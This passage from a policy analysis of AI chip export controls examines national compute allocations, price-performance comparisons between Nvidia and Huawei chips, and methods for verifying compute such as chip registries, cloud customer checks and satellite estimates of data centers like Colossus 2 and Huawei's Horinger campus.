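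A national total is much less effective at preventing the training of a particular model. BIS wanted countries with allocations to be able to develop models "short of the frontier", and Harithas puts the frontier at 10^26 operations of training compute. But a country with 50,000 H100s in one cluster, running at 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, could reach 10^26 in about 58 days. An approved operator with 320,000 could do so in about nine days. BIS could have refused to license such a large cluster or relied on an operator's security conditions, but the allocation alone would not have kept the country below the frontier.

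A country could also use its whole allocation on small clusters. If 50 companies each had 1,000 H100s, no single cluster could reach 10^26 operations in less than about eight years. A national total is therefore a better measure of how much AI a country can run than of which models it can train. Every country's allocation was also the same size, regardless of its population or existing data centers.

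A fixed total also becomes stricter over time unless BIS raises it, because chips improve. Harithas calculates that an allocation of about 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The capacity is nearly the same in each case, so the country keeps the compute it was promised but falls behind countries whose totals are growing. Moolenaar's percentage limits avoid this because they rise with the US total.

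### Can anyone keep the count?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that country limits would be almost impossible to follow. According to ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips*, a company could not know whether its next sale would take a country over the limit unless the government reviewed and added up every company's sales. ITIF gives the example of a country with an annual limit of 25,000 chips and three sellers that each want to ship 10,000. Together they would exceed the limit by 5,000, and the government would have to decide whose sales to cut.

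Sellers could not track the total themselves, as ITIF says, but the AI Diffusion Rule did not require them to. Sellers needed a license for anything that counted toward a country's allocation. Applicants had to state the aggregate TPP of each item and file a separate application for each capped country, according to rule text that CustomsMobile still reproduced in August 2026. BIS could add up the approvals and publish the result. This is roughly the government process that ITIF considered too burdensome, so its objection is better understood as being about cost and delay.

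Dividing the allocation remains a problem. Because approved licenses counted against it before delivery, an early applicant could use up room that its competitors needed, even if its customer later delayed the order. Companies would have had a reason to apply early and ask for too much. BIS could reduce hoarding by setting expiry dates or returning unused amounts to the allocation, but it would still choose which sales went ahead.

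For small orders, BIS instead relied on the buyer, which had to certify to each seller that it had not yet received 26,900,000 TPP under the exception that year. The seller sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping, and had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, equivalent to about 200 H100s.

Even so, a buyer could order 1,000 H100s from each of three sellers on the same day and truthfully give all three the certificate. If every order arrived, the buyer would have 3,000, well above the limit. BIS could spot the overlap from the advance notices, but only if someone compared them before the chips shipped.

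ITIF's objection applies more strongly to Moolenaar's limits, because the total includes chips that never go through US licensing. The table shows who would have the figures needed for each type of limit.

| Limit | What someone has to add up | Who has the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 26,900,000 TPP per company per year | Purchases under the exception | The buyer |
| 7 percent of an approved operator's compute in one country | The operator's own chips | The operator |
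| 790,000,000 TPP per country | Approved licenses | BIS |
| 50 percent of US sales of a product | The product's sales in the United States, China and Macau | The manufacturer |
| 10 or 5 percent of the US total | Chips in both countries, including Chinese-made ones; for the 5 percent limit, also other listed countries and rented chips abroad | Nobody has them all, so officials must estimate |

Estimation errors are a particular problem when the export allowance is whatever remains after subtracting existing compute from the limit. Suppose the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 5 percent limit is 1 million. Officials estimate that China and the other listed countries already have access to 800,000, but the true figure could be 25 percent higher or lower. The remaining allowance is then anywhere from zero to 400,000. With a 10 percent limit, it is between 1 million and 1.4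 million. The same error matters more under the stricter limit, and a seller preparing an application would have little idea whether its sale would push the total over that limit.

ITIF also predicted that foreign suppliers would fill the gap if the United States limited its exports. This was unlikely in the short term. Harithas judged that Huawei was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia, and the 200,000 Ascend chips projected for 2025 would have had about 2.4 billion TPP in total if all of them were 910Cs. Even if Huawei had exported every chip, that would have equaled only about three standard country allocations. The risk is greater over several years, because a country that expects to reach its limit has a reason to help develop another supplier.

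ITIF proposes controlling only the largest clusters, those with about 100,000 to 400,000 chips, instead of national totals. Few companies can build clusters this large, and the buildings are sometimes visible in satellite images. Most buyers would not have to account for their compute, but regulators would again have to decide where a cluster ends, and a country could accumulate any number of clusters with 90,000 chips each. A limit on the number of chips also allows more compute with each new generation of chips.

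## Would performance per dollar be a better measure?

In August 2025, President Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. That would be a large cut to a single chip's performance, but if Nvidia halved both the performance and the price, a buyer could order twice as many chips and get about the same computing power for about the same money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, based its case against the sale on this point. Its *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argues that the performance of large clusters matters more than that of individual chips, so the important comparison is performance per dollar.

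The argument holds only if the buyer can network the weaker chips in much the same way as the stronger ones. The buyer can then reach any total performance by adding chips, and the penalty for using weaker ones is the extra cost.

### What goes into the ratio

For a whole cluster, the formula is

price-performance = cluster performance ÷ cost of chips, servers, network, building and electricity over the cluster's life

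It is often easier to hold performance fixed and compare costs. If one cluster costs 25 percent more than another with the same performance, its performance per dollar is 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the other's.

An analyst also has to choose what "performance" means. Processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate answers. IFP's cost estimate starts from Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters used to train leading models. It assigns 71 percent of the cost to servers (including their chips), 19 percent to the network between servers and 10 percent to electricity. It leaves out the cost of the building.

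Electricity is a small share of the cost because the chips are so expensive. A server with eight B300s, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, draws up to 15.1 kilowatts. Running at full power for four years, it would use about 529,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $53,000, a tenth of the $530,000 that IFP estimates for the server.

### The B30A and the B300

The B30A, the chip under discussion in 2025, would reportedly have had one processor die and four stacks of memory, half as many of each as the B300. It would therefore have had half the B300's processing speed and memory bandwidth, so a buyer would have needed two B30A servers to replace one B300 server. IFP estimates the cost of the replacement as follows.

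| Cost | Assumption | B30A cost relative to B300 | Share of B300 cluster cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Two at $293,000 instead of one at $530,000 | 1.1 | 71% | 0.78 |
| Network | Twice as many chips to connect | 2.0 | 19% | 0.38 |
| Electricity | A B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server | 0.8 | 10% | 0.08 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.24** |

IFP rounds this to about 20 percent extra. Most of the difference comes from twice as much networking, while the servers cost only 10 percent more.

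Several of these inputs are guesses. No one was selling B30A servers, so IFP multiplied reported chip prices of $53,000 and $22,500 by 10 and 13 respectively, the ratios of server price to chip price for the H200 and for the H20, a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China. The power estimate is also based on the H200 and H20, but this comparison is weak because the H20 is a full-size chip with most of its processing speed disabled, whereas the B30A would have had half the silicon running at full speed. Two B30A servers might well draw as much power as one B300 server, but that would add only about 2 percentage points to the total.

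Utilization could matter more. IFP expects it to be similar for both chips because they have the same ratio of processing speed to memory bandwidth. But the B30A cluster has twice as many chips exchanging data across the network, which could lower its utilization. If it ran at 36 percent of its peak and the B300 cluster at 40 percent, the buyer would need 11 percent more of everything, and the extra cost would rise to nearly 40 percent.

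The next table varies the two prices. It keeps the B300 at $53,000 and the rest of each B30A server at $112,500, the amount IFP's figures imply. The electricity price is the same for both clusters. Without IFP's rounding, the starting point is 1.25.

| Price of a B30A | Electricity at half price | Electricity at IFP's price | Electricity at double price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
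| $22,500 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| $30,000 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| $45,000 | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.65 |

Each $1,000 change in the chip's price changes the result by about 2 percentage points. At the reported chip price, a fourfold change in the price of electricity changes it by only 6 points. A subsidy of about half the chip's price would remove the cost penalty.

IFP points out that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers get 2.5 times as much processing performance per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. But if electricity is 10 percent of a cluster's cost, using 2.5 times as much adds only 15 percent to the total. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* likewise suggests that the full costs of the two companies' systems might not be very different.

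Chip prices are a bigger problem for Huawei. IFP estimates that the B30A would offer 2.9 times as much TPP per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Part of that advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the Ascend lacks. At 8 bits, the ratio falls to about 1.9.

### Hopper against Blackwell

In December 2025, the Trump administration was deciding whether to allow sales of the H200, a chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) applied the same method but used cloud rental prices as a stand-in for server prices.

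| Server with eight chips | 8-bit peak, petaflops | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Median rent per hour | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 36 | 64 | $41.24 | 15.1 kW |
| B200 | 36 | 64 | $35.40 | 14.3 kW |
| H200 | 16 | 38.4 | $22.58 | 10.2 kW |

It takes 2.25 H200 servers to match the peak 8-bit performance of one B300 server. Together they cost 1.23 times as much to rent, need 2.25 times as much networking and use 1.52 times as much electricity. With the same weights as before, the H200 cluster costs 1.45 times as much as the B300 cluster. IFP puts the extra cost at about 50 percent, so the H200 has roughly 70 percent of the B300's price-performance.

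That result applies to 8-bit training. The same inputs produce quite different rankings for other work. Each row of this table shows costs relative to a B300 cluster, which is set to 1.00.

| What the cluster has to match | B200 cluster | H200 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The B300's 8-bit peak | 0.89 | 1.45 |
| The B300's 4-bit peak | 1.34 | 4.36 |
| The B300's memory bandwidth | 0.89 | 1.08 |

The B200 is a better buy than the B300 at 8 bits and a worse one at 4 bits. The H200 is nearly as good as the B300 for work that depends on memory bandwidth, but it has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it has to run at 8 bits. IFP used 8 bits as its standard for training because it knew of no leading developer using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed for large training runs. As developers learn to use that speed, an H200 cluster's relative cost for training could triple even if prices stay the same.

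The method can also show how much the existing chip limits add to a buyer's costs. The V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, needs no export license. By IFP's figures, matching one B300 server would take 36 V100 servers and cost about ten times as much. That estimate is probably too high, because IFP assumes the same networking cost per chip, and someone building with such slow chips could use cheaper links. The comparison also uses the V100's 16-bit speed but the B300's 8-bit speed.

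Nvidia claims a much larger lead for Blackwell, advertising the GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200 at answering users' requests. IFP divides that figure by 2 because the test compared 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 because the H200s had poorer links, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. That leaves the GB200 with about 1.7 times the H200's performance per dollar.

The 3.5 is the least convincing of these adjustments because it assumes that a buyer can connect far more than eight H200s through Nvidia's fastest links. One 2023 product did this, but Nvidia no longer appears to sell it. Industry experts told IFP that H200s in ordinary eight-chip servers would be 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective than Blackwells at running a typical large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the model for each word. The buyer can't network the two chips in similar ways for that kind of work,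 so adding more H200s is a much poorer substitute for Blackwells.

### Silicon area as a stand-in for cost

Performance density already gives US export controls a rough measure of cost, because a ceiling on it sets a minimum amount of silicon for each unit of performance. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the metric to keep people from evading the controls with smaller chips, not to measure cost.

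An explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, connects density with cost more clearly. It describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations into each square millimeter, which usually saves energy and makes training cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *Zen 4c*, on AMD's server processors, similarly counts performance per square millimeter among "the fundamental units of cost".

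Area affects cost in two ways. Manufacturers make chips on round wafers of silicon, and a larger die means fewer dies per wafer. A larger die is also more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work is

yield = e^(−defects per square centimeter × area in square centimeters)

Epoch AI reports that Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimeters each in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950, probably because smaller dies are less likely to have defects. If the manufacturing process leaves 0.3 defects per square centimeter, about 14 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 30 percent of the smaller ones. Each working large die would cost about 3.7 times as much as a working small one, despite having only 1.7 times the area. In practice, manufacturers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts.

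This relationship holds best for chips made by the same process. Wafers from older factories are cheaper, so a chip can have low density without being expensive for its performance. The area count also leaves out memory stacks, which are a large part of an AI chip's cost, so the H100 and H200 have the same density.

The H20 exposed a more serious weakness in the density rule. A week after BIS announced the rule, *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) predicted that Nvidia could not design a competitive chip around it and would have to go back to something like the V100. Nvidia instead disabled most of the processing speed of its large Hopper die. The resulting H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. Because the die measures 814 square millimeters, its density is about 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. *Wafer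 Wars* had noted that padding a chip with blank silicon would not work, but the H20's whole die still counted, even with most of its speed disabled. According to CSET, a BIS official confirmed in November 2023 that the entire area of an advanced logic die counts.

The H20 uses as much processor silicon as an H100 but has only 15 percent of its processing speed. It would have been a terrible deal if priced by its silicon, but Nvidia could charge whatever Chinese customers would pay. IFP cites reported prices of $10,000 to $13,000 for an H20 and $40,000 to $55,000 for an H200. At those prices, the H20 offered roughly half to four-fifths as much 8-bit speed per dollar as the H200. It also offered at least two and a half times as much memory bandwidth per dollar, because Nvidia had kept the memory fast. The density rule increased the amount of silicon used per operation, and Nvidia absorbed much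 of the added cost by accepting a lower profit margin.

IFP estimates that the H20 is also about 20 percent faster than the H100 at running models. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists it among the best chips that Nvidia could export under the 2025 limits. A chip optimized within the rules could do even better. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for compliant designs and found that the best were 4 percent faster than a restricted chip at processing a user's prompt and 27 percent faster at generating the answer. They also found that combining the usual ratings with features of a chip's design predicted its performance on real work much more precisely than peak speed alone.

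Density can also restrict chips that few people were worried about. Patel and colleagues were surprised that the rule covered Nvidia's L4, a small, efficient data center chip that they considered well below what even strong supporters of controls wanted to restrict. To build a large training cluster from L4s, a buyer would need a great many of them, plus the servers and cables to connect them. Density leaves out those costs because it measures only the chip itself.

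### Whose price?

A direct measure of cost would avoid some of these problems, but regulators would need a price. Buyers and sellers negotiate prices privately, and reported prices for a single H200 vary enough to change the result. Rents are easier to find, but they change with demand and as newer chips arrive. If B300 rents stayed the same, the H200 cluster's extra cost would fall from 45 to 24 percent if H200 rents fell by 25 percent, and rise to 67 percent if they rose by 25 percent. The same chip could therefore pass a test when the seller applied for a license and fail it by delivery.

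A seller could also change the result deliberately. If a rule allowed exports only of chips with less than 75 percent of the B300's price-performance at the cluster level, the B30A would fail at $22,500, with about 80 percent, but pass at $27,000, with just over 74 percent. Nvidia could comply by charging more for the same hardware, then return the money through rebates, free software or cheap networking equipment. Regulators would have to examine the whole commercial relationship to find the real price.

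Subsidies raise a similar problem. IFP expects the Chinese government to cover part of the extra cost of H200 clusters, and its forecasts allow for up to $15 billion in subsidies. A regulator could use the price the seller receives, which is on the invoice, or the price the buyer pays after subsidies. The price after subsidies better reflects how much compute the buyer can afford, but it may be impossible to establish.

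Export controls affect the price of chips. If a ban makes a chip scarce in China, smugglers can charge more for it, which lowers its performance per dollar there. A regulator who relied on Chinese prices could mistake this effect of the ban for a sign that the chip had become less important, and lift the ban.

### When money is not the constraint

IFP's argument assumes that a buyer with enough money can get more chips. In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had "never been the problem" for the company, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. IFP cites the remark from a translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. If Liang was right, a 25 percent cost penalty would have mattered little to DeepSeek compared with whether it could buy the chips at all.

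Money has since become more important to the company. DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in its first outside funding round in May 2026, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Fortune (2026) reported that by July it was seeking more, partly to expand its computing capacity. According to minutes of an investor meeting, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed as authentic, Liang blamed China's disadvantage on limited computing resources. The minutes mention both the purchase restrictions and lower investment than in the United States.

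Supply also limits what Chinese manufacturers can offer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese AI chips have historically been cost-competitive but available only in lower quantities. IFP collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 production, which ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, while US companies were on course to produce 3.67 million. A subsidy might make Huawei's chips cheaper, but it would not quickly give Huawei more factories.

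The buyer's government can also restrict supply. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because Beijing had not allowed it, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The H200's performance per dollar was therefore irrelevant to its sales there.

IFP recognizes this limitation, since it treats price-performance and the number of chips a company can produce as the two main considerations. If supply is fixed, a cap on quantity does more to limit a buyer's total compute than a rule about price-performance. A buyer who can get only 10,000 chips will have the same capacity whether each chip costs $20,000 or $40,000.

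### A test for licensing decisions

No one appears to have proposed performance per dollar as a legal threshold. IFP used it to argue against approving particular chips. When IFP recommended a new parameter for the export rules in 2025, it chose memory bandwidth, which is printed on a data sheet. The January 2026 policy on exports to China also relies on specifications, which IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes as proxies for the ability to train advanced AI. The policy's volume limit, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains it, is not measured in dollars, and neither is the national cap in the House Select Committee on the CCP's 2025 letter.

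Price-performance is better suited to deciding which chips to license, because an official can make that decision using a range. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish an extra cost of 25 percent from one of 35 percent, but they are good enough to distinguish the B30A from the V100. For the same performance, a B30A cluster costs roughly 1.25 times as much as a B300 cluster, and a V100 cluster perhaps ten times as much. By this measure, licensing the B30A looks like a major concession, even though the chip is only half as fast as the B300.

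An official could also use the ratio to estimate how much compute a sale would add. IFP assumes in its forecasts that, before subsidies, Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have on Blackwells. At 70 percent of the Blackwells' price-performance, the H200s would provide 70 percent as much compute for that money. The forecast still depends on Chinese demand, American supply and whether developers use 4-bit arithmetic, so IFP gives a range. With no exports or smuggling, it expects the United States to add 21 to 49 times as much compute as China in 2026. With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage would fall to less than 7 times, and in some scenarios almost disappear.

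## What would have to be observed or reported to apply these metrics?

Price-performance depends on prices that buyers and sellers keep private, and the other metrics depend on other facts that are also private. Anyone can read a chip's rating on its data sheet, but a regulator has to get almost everything else from companies or estimate it from outside.

| Metric | Facts needed | Who has them | When they become known | How to check them |
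|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one chip | Peak speed, bit length, silicon area | Manufacturer | Before the first sale | Data sheet, laboratory test |
| Installed capacity of a site | Number and type of chips | Operator, chip owner | On delivery | Serial numbers, site visit, power use |
| Networked capacity | The same, plus the links between machines and between sites | Operator, network supplier | At the design stage, then after every upgrade | Network plans, inspection of cables, traffic logs |
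| Compute supplied to certain customers | Chips each customer can use at once, and the customer's ultimate parent | Cloud provider, resellers | When the contract starts, then as use changes | Billing records, ownership documents |
| A buyer's total | All the chips a company owns or rents | The buyer | As it buys and rents | Sellers' and cloud providers' records |
| A country's total | Chips installed there and, in some versions, rented abroad | Nobody has all the figures | Often months later | Sales data, production estimates, satellite images |
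| Price-performance | Performance, full costs, rebates and subsidies | Buyer, seller and sometimes a government | At the time of the contract | Invoices and audits |
| Delivered performance | Utilization of each large workload | Operator or customer | While the chips are running | Benchmarks, workload logs |

An exporter has to decide before shipping the chips whether it needs a license. The operator may not sign customers or connect a second site until months later, so most of these metrics require continued reporting after the sale.

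### Sales records, registries and location checks

A manufacturer knows how many chips it has sold and to whom, and customs records show where they went. Adding up these records gives a reasonable first estimate of what a company or country has bought. The chips become harder to trace when a server maker builds them into machines and a distributor resells them. Sales records also don't show which chips still work.

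A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, type, owner and location, and owners would update the entry whenever they sold, moved or scrapped the chip. An inspector could check the registry by sampling. If an operator had registered 10,000 chips but secretly sold 500 of them, an inspector who looked for 100 chips chosen at random would have a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding at least one missing. If the operator had sold only 100, the chance would fall to 63 percent.

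Sampling finds registered chips that have gone missing, but not chips that the operator never registered. To find those, the inspector would have to search the racks or compare the site's power use with its declared hardware.

Location checks could cover the time between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in China, which is more than 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because indirect cable routes and busy networks also delay replies.

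In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga argues that the most advanced chips can already support these checks. A smuggler could take the chips offline, but the missing replies would alert the authorities. Faking a location would be harder, since it might require extracting a secret key from each chip and forging thousands of precisely timed replies. Burga thinks only a state-backed group with physical access could do this at scale. But some legitimate data centers may also keep their chips offline, and regulators would need another way to check those.

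Burga proposed making purchase limits depend on whether chips have certified security features. The proposal would have lowered the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order limit from 26,900,000 to 3,200,000 TPP a year for companies in higher-risk countries, unless the chips had these features. The same condition could apply to other purchase limits.

The method locates a chip to within tens or hundreds of miles, which is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China and helps with country totals. It can't show whether two groups of chips are in the same building, whether fast links connect them, or who is using them.

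### Operators' inventories, network plans and logs

The operator has the best records of what is in a data center, which is why BIS's abandoned 2024 proposal relied on companies to report their own clusters. An inventory lists the number and model of the chips. A network plan shows the switches, ports and cables, so an inspector can calculate the bandwidth between any two groups of servers. The inspector could then check the plan against the installed cables and the traffic logs.

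A single inspection would not be enough, because an operator could pass it with slow links and install fast ones later without buying more chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) note in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that an operator can easily upgrade an inadequate network, usually for about 10 to 20 percent of the supercomputer's total cost.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log what their chips are doing, so that others can verify that the companies have slowed their research on more capable models. Each company would record the chip-hours each workload used, along with the chip type, the time, the user and, if the workload ran a model, which model. It would convert the total to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, estimate how much hardware was idle, and publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would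 check it.

Such an audit can start by comparing the chip-hours in the logs with the total the company's chips could provide. If a company has 100,000 H100s, they provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the logs account for 31 million, the other 2.6 million must be spare chips, downtime, new racks not yet in use, or hidden work. This check works only if the auditor knows the number of chips independently, and it misses undeclared compute that the company rents elsewhere.

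Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to show how a company divides its compute among research, customers and other uses, but not to rule out a forbidden training run. Six percent of 33.6 million chip-hours is about 2 million, enough for an H100 cluster running at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization to perform nearly 3 × 10^24 operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations.

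Anthropic has offered to disclose some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements for the public to follow. The company also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access.

### What cloud providers know about their customers

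When a company rents chips, the provider has records that export authorities lack. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 comment to BIS, proposed using these records for customer checks similar to those at banks. Providers would verify the identity and owners of any customer whose use passed a threshold, initially 10^26 training operations. They would refuse compute above the threshold to companies on the US government's trade blacklist, but not to every company from a given country.

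Providers would measure use in chip-hours, which they already record for billing. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. Heim and Egan suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, or 35 million and 56 million hours. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. A provider that assumed full utilization, to be safe, would set the threshold at 28 million hours.

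This scheme measures the chip-hours a customer uses, whereas the November 2026 US rule limits how many chips a customer can use at one time. A customer with 758 H100s, about the number at the US threshold, uses 6.6 million chip-hours in a year and would take more than five years to trigger the scheme's first warning. To apply the US rule, a provider would need to know how many chips each customer can use at once, which ordinary billing records should show if they include start and end times. The rule also expects companies to perform due diligence on their customers' owners.

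Customers could evade the checks by splitting a workload among several providers. Heim and Egan suggest that providers share information about customers close to the threshold. They could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without revealing the others. Every six months, providers would also report the total compute contracted to each region. A sudden rise in use below the threshold could indicate that customers were splitting their work, although ordinary growth would look similar.

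Without reading a customer's data, a provider can also look for signs that separate training from answering users' requests.

- Only training needs fast links across a very large group of chips.
- Most training traffic stays inside the cluster. A service for users constantly sends short replies to many outside addresses.
- Use of a public service often dips at night. Training tends to keep the links busy at all hours, in a regular pattern across thousands of chips.

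Heim and Egan present these signs as early research. The signs seem most reliable for the largest runs, which are easy to notice anyway because a customer has to negotiate for that many chips. They would be less useful for applying the US rule's exemption for recommender systems, since a shopping site and a chatbot both respond to large numbers of users.

Customer checks also depend on the provider knowing its real customer. A reseller or shell company can stand between them, so Heim and Egan want providers to identify the people who ultimately own each customer. If a developer owns its data centers, there is no cloud provider to carry out the checks.

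### Estimating a data center from outside

Power and construction records are the main evidence when the operator doesn't cooperate. Utilities often learn how much electricity a data center will need long before it opens. Local authorities may publish permits that list backup generators and buildings. Satellite images show whether the builder has followed the plans.

Each of these records can mislead if used alone. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 &amp; 2*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center near Memphis runs mainly on its own gas turbines and batteries, so grid records would miss most of its power. Backup generator capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but many of the largest AI data centers have far less.

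The research group Epoch AI combines these sources. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites need cooling equipment outside the building, where satellites can see it. Analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. The formula is

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

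IT power is the electricity the computers themselves can draw. The overhead accounts for the heat that comes from lighting and power supplies.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha and estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which standard conversions translate to about 212 megawatts of cooling capacity.

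Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure. In practice, the results fell between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other sources, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it may do worse at new sites. The group expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time.

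The type of cooling equipment matters more than the number of units. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Analysts could compare several kinds of evidence for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile from August 2026, puts the site at 946 megawatts of IT power and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing described a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI treated the 210 megawatts as the power of the AI servers and added 14 percent for other computing equipment, which gives 239 megawatts. With the filing's later phases, the estimate reached 946 megawatts by June. The visible cooling supported about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900, so the three methods agreed to within roughly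 11 percent.

Newer data from Epoch AI put the site at 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, so a report on the largest sites can be out of date within months.

Outside observation can also correct an operator's claims. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI's images showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

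### From megawatts to H100-equivalents at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a harder case because Huawei has disclosed much less. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of four buildings with dense cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adds details for each building. Readers can retrace the estimate using both sources.

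| Step | Result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate IT power from the cooling equipment | 286 MW | Usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| Multiply by the share of racks in use, about 76 percent | about 217 MW | The share is for the whole Horinger New Area, not just Huawei's campus |
| Leave out a building that is not yet running | 170 MW | The evidence is indirect, such as moving fans, water vapor and parked cars |
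| Divide by about 1.5 kW per chip | about 113,000 chips | Analysts inferred the types of chip from Huawei's sales, assuming four months from sale to use |
| Convert to H100-equivalents, at 0.76 for each Ascend 910C | about 81,000 | The conversion uses theoretical peak speed |

Dividing the published total power by the published number of chips gives 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which includes each chip's share of server and network power. About 105,000 of the chips are Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 are the older, slower 910Bs.

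An error of a factor of 1.4 in the power estimate would alone move the result to 58,000 or 113,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent confidence interval, which also reflects uncertainty in the other steps, runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

Whether that is precise enough depends on the threshold. The 2023 executive order's threshold was equivalent to about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits or 101,000 at 16 bits. Horinger's central estimate falls between the two, and the interval extends beyond both, so satellite images could not be used to determine whether the site had to report. The site's total is clearly above the threshold in the November 2026 rule, but that rule counts compute supplied to certain customers, and satellite images don't show who the customers are.

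Analysts also have to identify the chips correctly, because the same power supports very different amounts of compute depending on the chip. Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt in Epoch AI's August figures, and Horinger has about 480. The figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* work out to about 840 for a site with several generations of Google's own chips. Applying Colossus 2's ratio to Horinger would make the estimate about two and a half times too high.

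The comparison between sites is more reliable than the exact totals. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or 5.5 percent using the newer Colossus 2 figure. Even at the top of its confidence interval, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

### What outside observers miss

Public sources do not cover many data centers. Pilz and colleagues used news reports, company announcements and other public sources to collect data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of global capacity. It includes 20 to 37 percent of H100s, but less than 4 percent of Google's chips and about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for China. Coverage by company ranges from 43 percent for Meta to zero for Apple.

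Satellite images and chip sales data have helped since then. Epoch AI estimated that its data center database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026. The confidence interval is wide (30 to 79 percent) because the total is also an estimate. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

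Analysts can also disagree about the sites they do see. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI ranked Amazon's Indiana campus as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders would find it hard to identify the cause because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies instead of publishing it.

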